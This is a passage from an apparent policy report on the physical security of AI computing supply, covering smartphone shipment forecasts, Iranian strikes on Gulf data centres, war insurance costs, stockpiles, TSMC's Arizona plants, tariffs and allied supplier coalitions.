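People who buy cheap phones would lose the most. Shipments of phones under $200 would fall by 353 million between 2025 and 2027, more than the 314 million drop in the whole market. Shipments of more expensive phones would rise from about 734 million to 773 million, partly because some models that used to cost less than $200 now cost more. Apple's shipments would fall by only 2.8 per cent in 2027, compared with 15.8 per cent for Android phones. 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026) adds that China's phone market would shrink by 16.2 per cent. It also notes that average prices are rising partly because fewer cheap phones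 are on sale, so the price of a given model has risen less than the average.

In August, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) forecast a larger fall in smartphone shipments for 2026 than IDC does now. But IDC has since cut its 2027 forecast by 72 million phones, and it expects no relief before the second half of 2028. *Think PC prices are bad now?* (Hunt, 2026) reports that PC sales are unlikely to recover even if demand for AI cools.

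So far AI has caused this shortage more than it has suffered from it. Weak phone sales even help AI companies by leaving them more of TSMC's advanced wafers, since phone makers need fewer. The Decoder cites a forecast by SemiAnalysis that AI will take about 86 per cent of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity by 2027. Newcomers to AI, such as a government building its own data centre, are worse placed than established buyers with long-term contracts, even if no export control applies to them.

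### Iranian strikes on data centres

Data centres can be targets in war. In March 2026, during its war with the United States, Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Iran's military also threatened the Stargate UAE cluster. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz and damage to shipping made it harder to get building materials to new sites.

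Many ordinary insurance policies exclude war. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that war cover in the Gulf became nineteen times as expensive, at $5 million for $100 million of coverage. If a $40 billion data centre insured its full value at that rate, it would pay:

40 billion × 0.05 = $2 billion a year

The Carnegie paper models how the war could affect the Emirates' appeal as a place to build data centres. Before the war, a data centre there was worth about 3.5 per cent more over its life than one in the United States, mainly because builders could finish it sooner. A six-month delay, higher construction costs and annual insurance of 0.5 per cent of the investment would make it worth 1.7 per cent less than the American one. A year's delay and insurance of 1 per cent would make it worth 7.8 per cent less. These premiums are much lower than the quoted 5 per cent, so the model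 may understate the damage if premiums stay near that level or if owners insure most of their investment.

The strikes weaken the case for placing a large share of American AI computing in the Gulf, because export licences and promises about Chinese customers can protect the chips from diversion but not from drone attacks.

### Stockpiles, factories and tariffs

The cheapest protection is a stock of minerals. The United States uses about 20,000 kilograms of gallium a year. At $580 per kilogram, a full year's supply would cost:

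20,000 × 580 = $11.6 million

AI chips are poorly suited to stockpiling. Three months of Nvidia's output at $35,000 per chip would cost about $52 billion and lose perhaps $9 billion to $17 billion in value each year as newer chips appeared. An owner would do better to install the chips and use them. In a crisis, a government could then ask data centres to move computing power from less urgent work to hospitals or the armed forces, though the rules for this would need to be agreed in advance.

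New factories protect against a longer interruption but take years to build. TSMC announced its Arizona project in 2020, and Nvidia's Blackwell processors entered volume production there in October 2025. Borecraft's *TSMC’s Arizona fab is finally profitable after $1.25B in losses* (2026) cites an estimate by AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, that chips made there cost 5 to 20 per cent more. This matters little for AI, because the processor silicon in a B200 costs $900, so even a 20 per cent increase adds $180 to a chip that sells for more than $30,000.

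The $6.6 billion American grant to TSMC also looks reasonable as insurance. If there were a 10 per cent chance of a blockade during the plants' lifetime, the expected American loss would be about $100 billion, and the grant would pay for itself if it cut that loss by 7 per cent. But the plants cannot yet reduce this loss much, because packaging is still done in Taiwan.

Tariffs are a clumsier way to bring production home. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 20 per cent tariff on servers assembled in Taiwan, with buyers bearing 60 per cent of it, would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre $172 million over its life. For a chip priced at $35,000, the buyer's part comes to:

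35,000 × 0.2 × 0.6 = $4,200

This is 23 times the extra cost of making the silicon in Arizona. Such a tariff gives companies a strong reason to move, but they cannot move until the packaging and assembly plants exist. Until then, the tariff mostly makes American data centres more expensive.

### Coalitions of suppliers

Governments can share these costs. The American-led Pax Silica alliance includes Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the European Union, so its members make most of the world's advanced chipmaking machines and HBM. Washington says it plans to create an investment consortium for the alliance. In June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues called Pax Silica a good first step but found few signs of how Washington would carry it out. How much the alliance improves physical security will depend on whether it pays for projects that companies would not otherwise build, such as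 packaging plants and mineral refineries.

The Carnegie paper proposes a wider "compute coalition", an informal network of democracies. Members would speed up approvals for each other's data centres, invest together in minerals and share research on AI safety. The paper's main argument for faster approvals is that each year of delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million, more than doubling its electricity price would. A large project takes about 24 months in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. The paper acknowledges that its figures depend on many uncertain assumptions, but they suggest that governments can attract data centres more cheaply by shortening queues for grid connections than by cutting taxes.

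About three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing was in the United States in 2025. Spreading more of it across Canada, northern Europe and Australia would limit the damage from an attack or a power failure in one place. It would not reduce the damage from a blockade of Taiwan, because the new data centres would need the same chips. The coalition would need a common plan for chip packaging as well as for data centres.

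| Protection | Main cost | Time needed | If Taiwan is cut off | If a government refuses supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year's gallium in stock | About $12 million for the United States | Months | Little help | Covers a Chinese ban |
| Three months of Nvidia chips in stock | About $52 billion, plus lost value | Long while chips are scarce | Three months' supply | Three months' supply |
| Chip and packaging plants in the United States | Billions in subsidies | Five years or more | Strong help once packaging exists | Little help against Washington |
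| Data centres in several allied countries | Mostly private money | Two to four years | No new chips | Some bargaining power for the host |

Chip plants in Arizona reduce buyers' risk from a war over Taiwan, but they can leave foreign buyers more exposed to American export controls. An American company gets the protection without adding a foreign supplier. A German or Japanese buyer would get more of its chips from American soil, where Washington can stop an export directly, without relying on the foreign direct product rule. Packaging plants in Japan or Europe would protect these buyers better against both risks, though the rule could still cover the chips.
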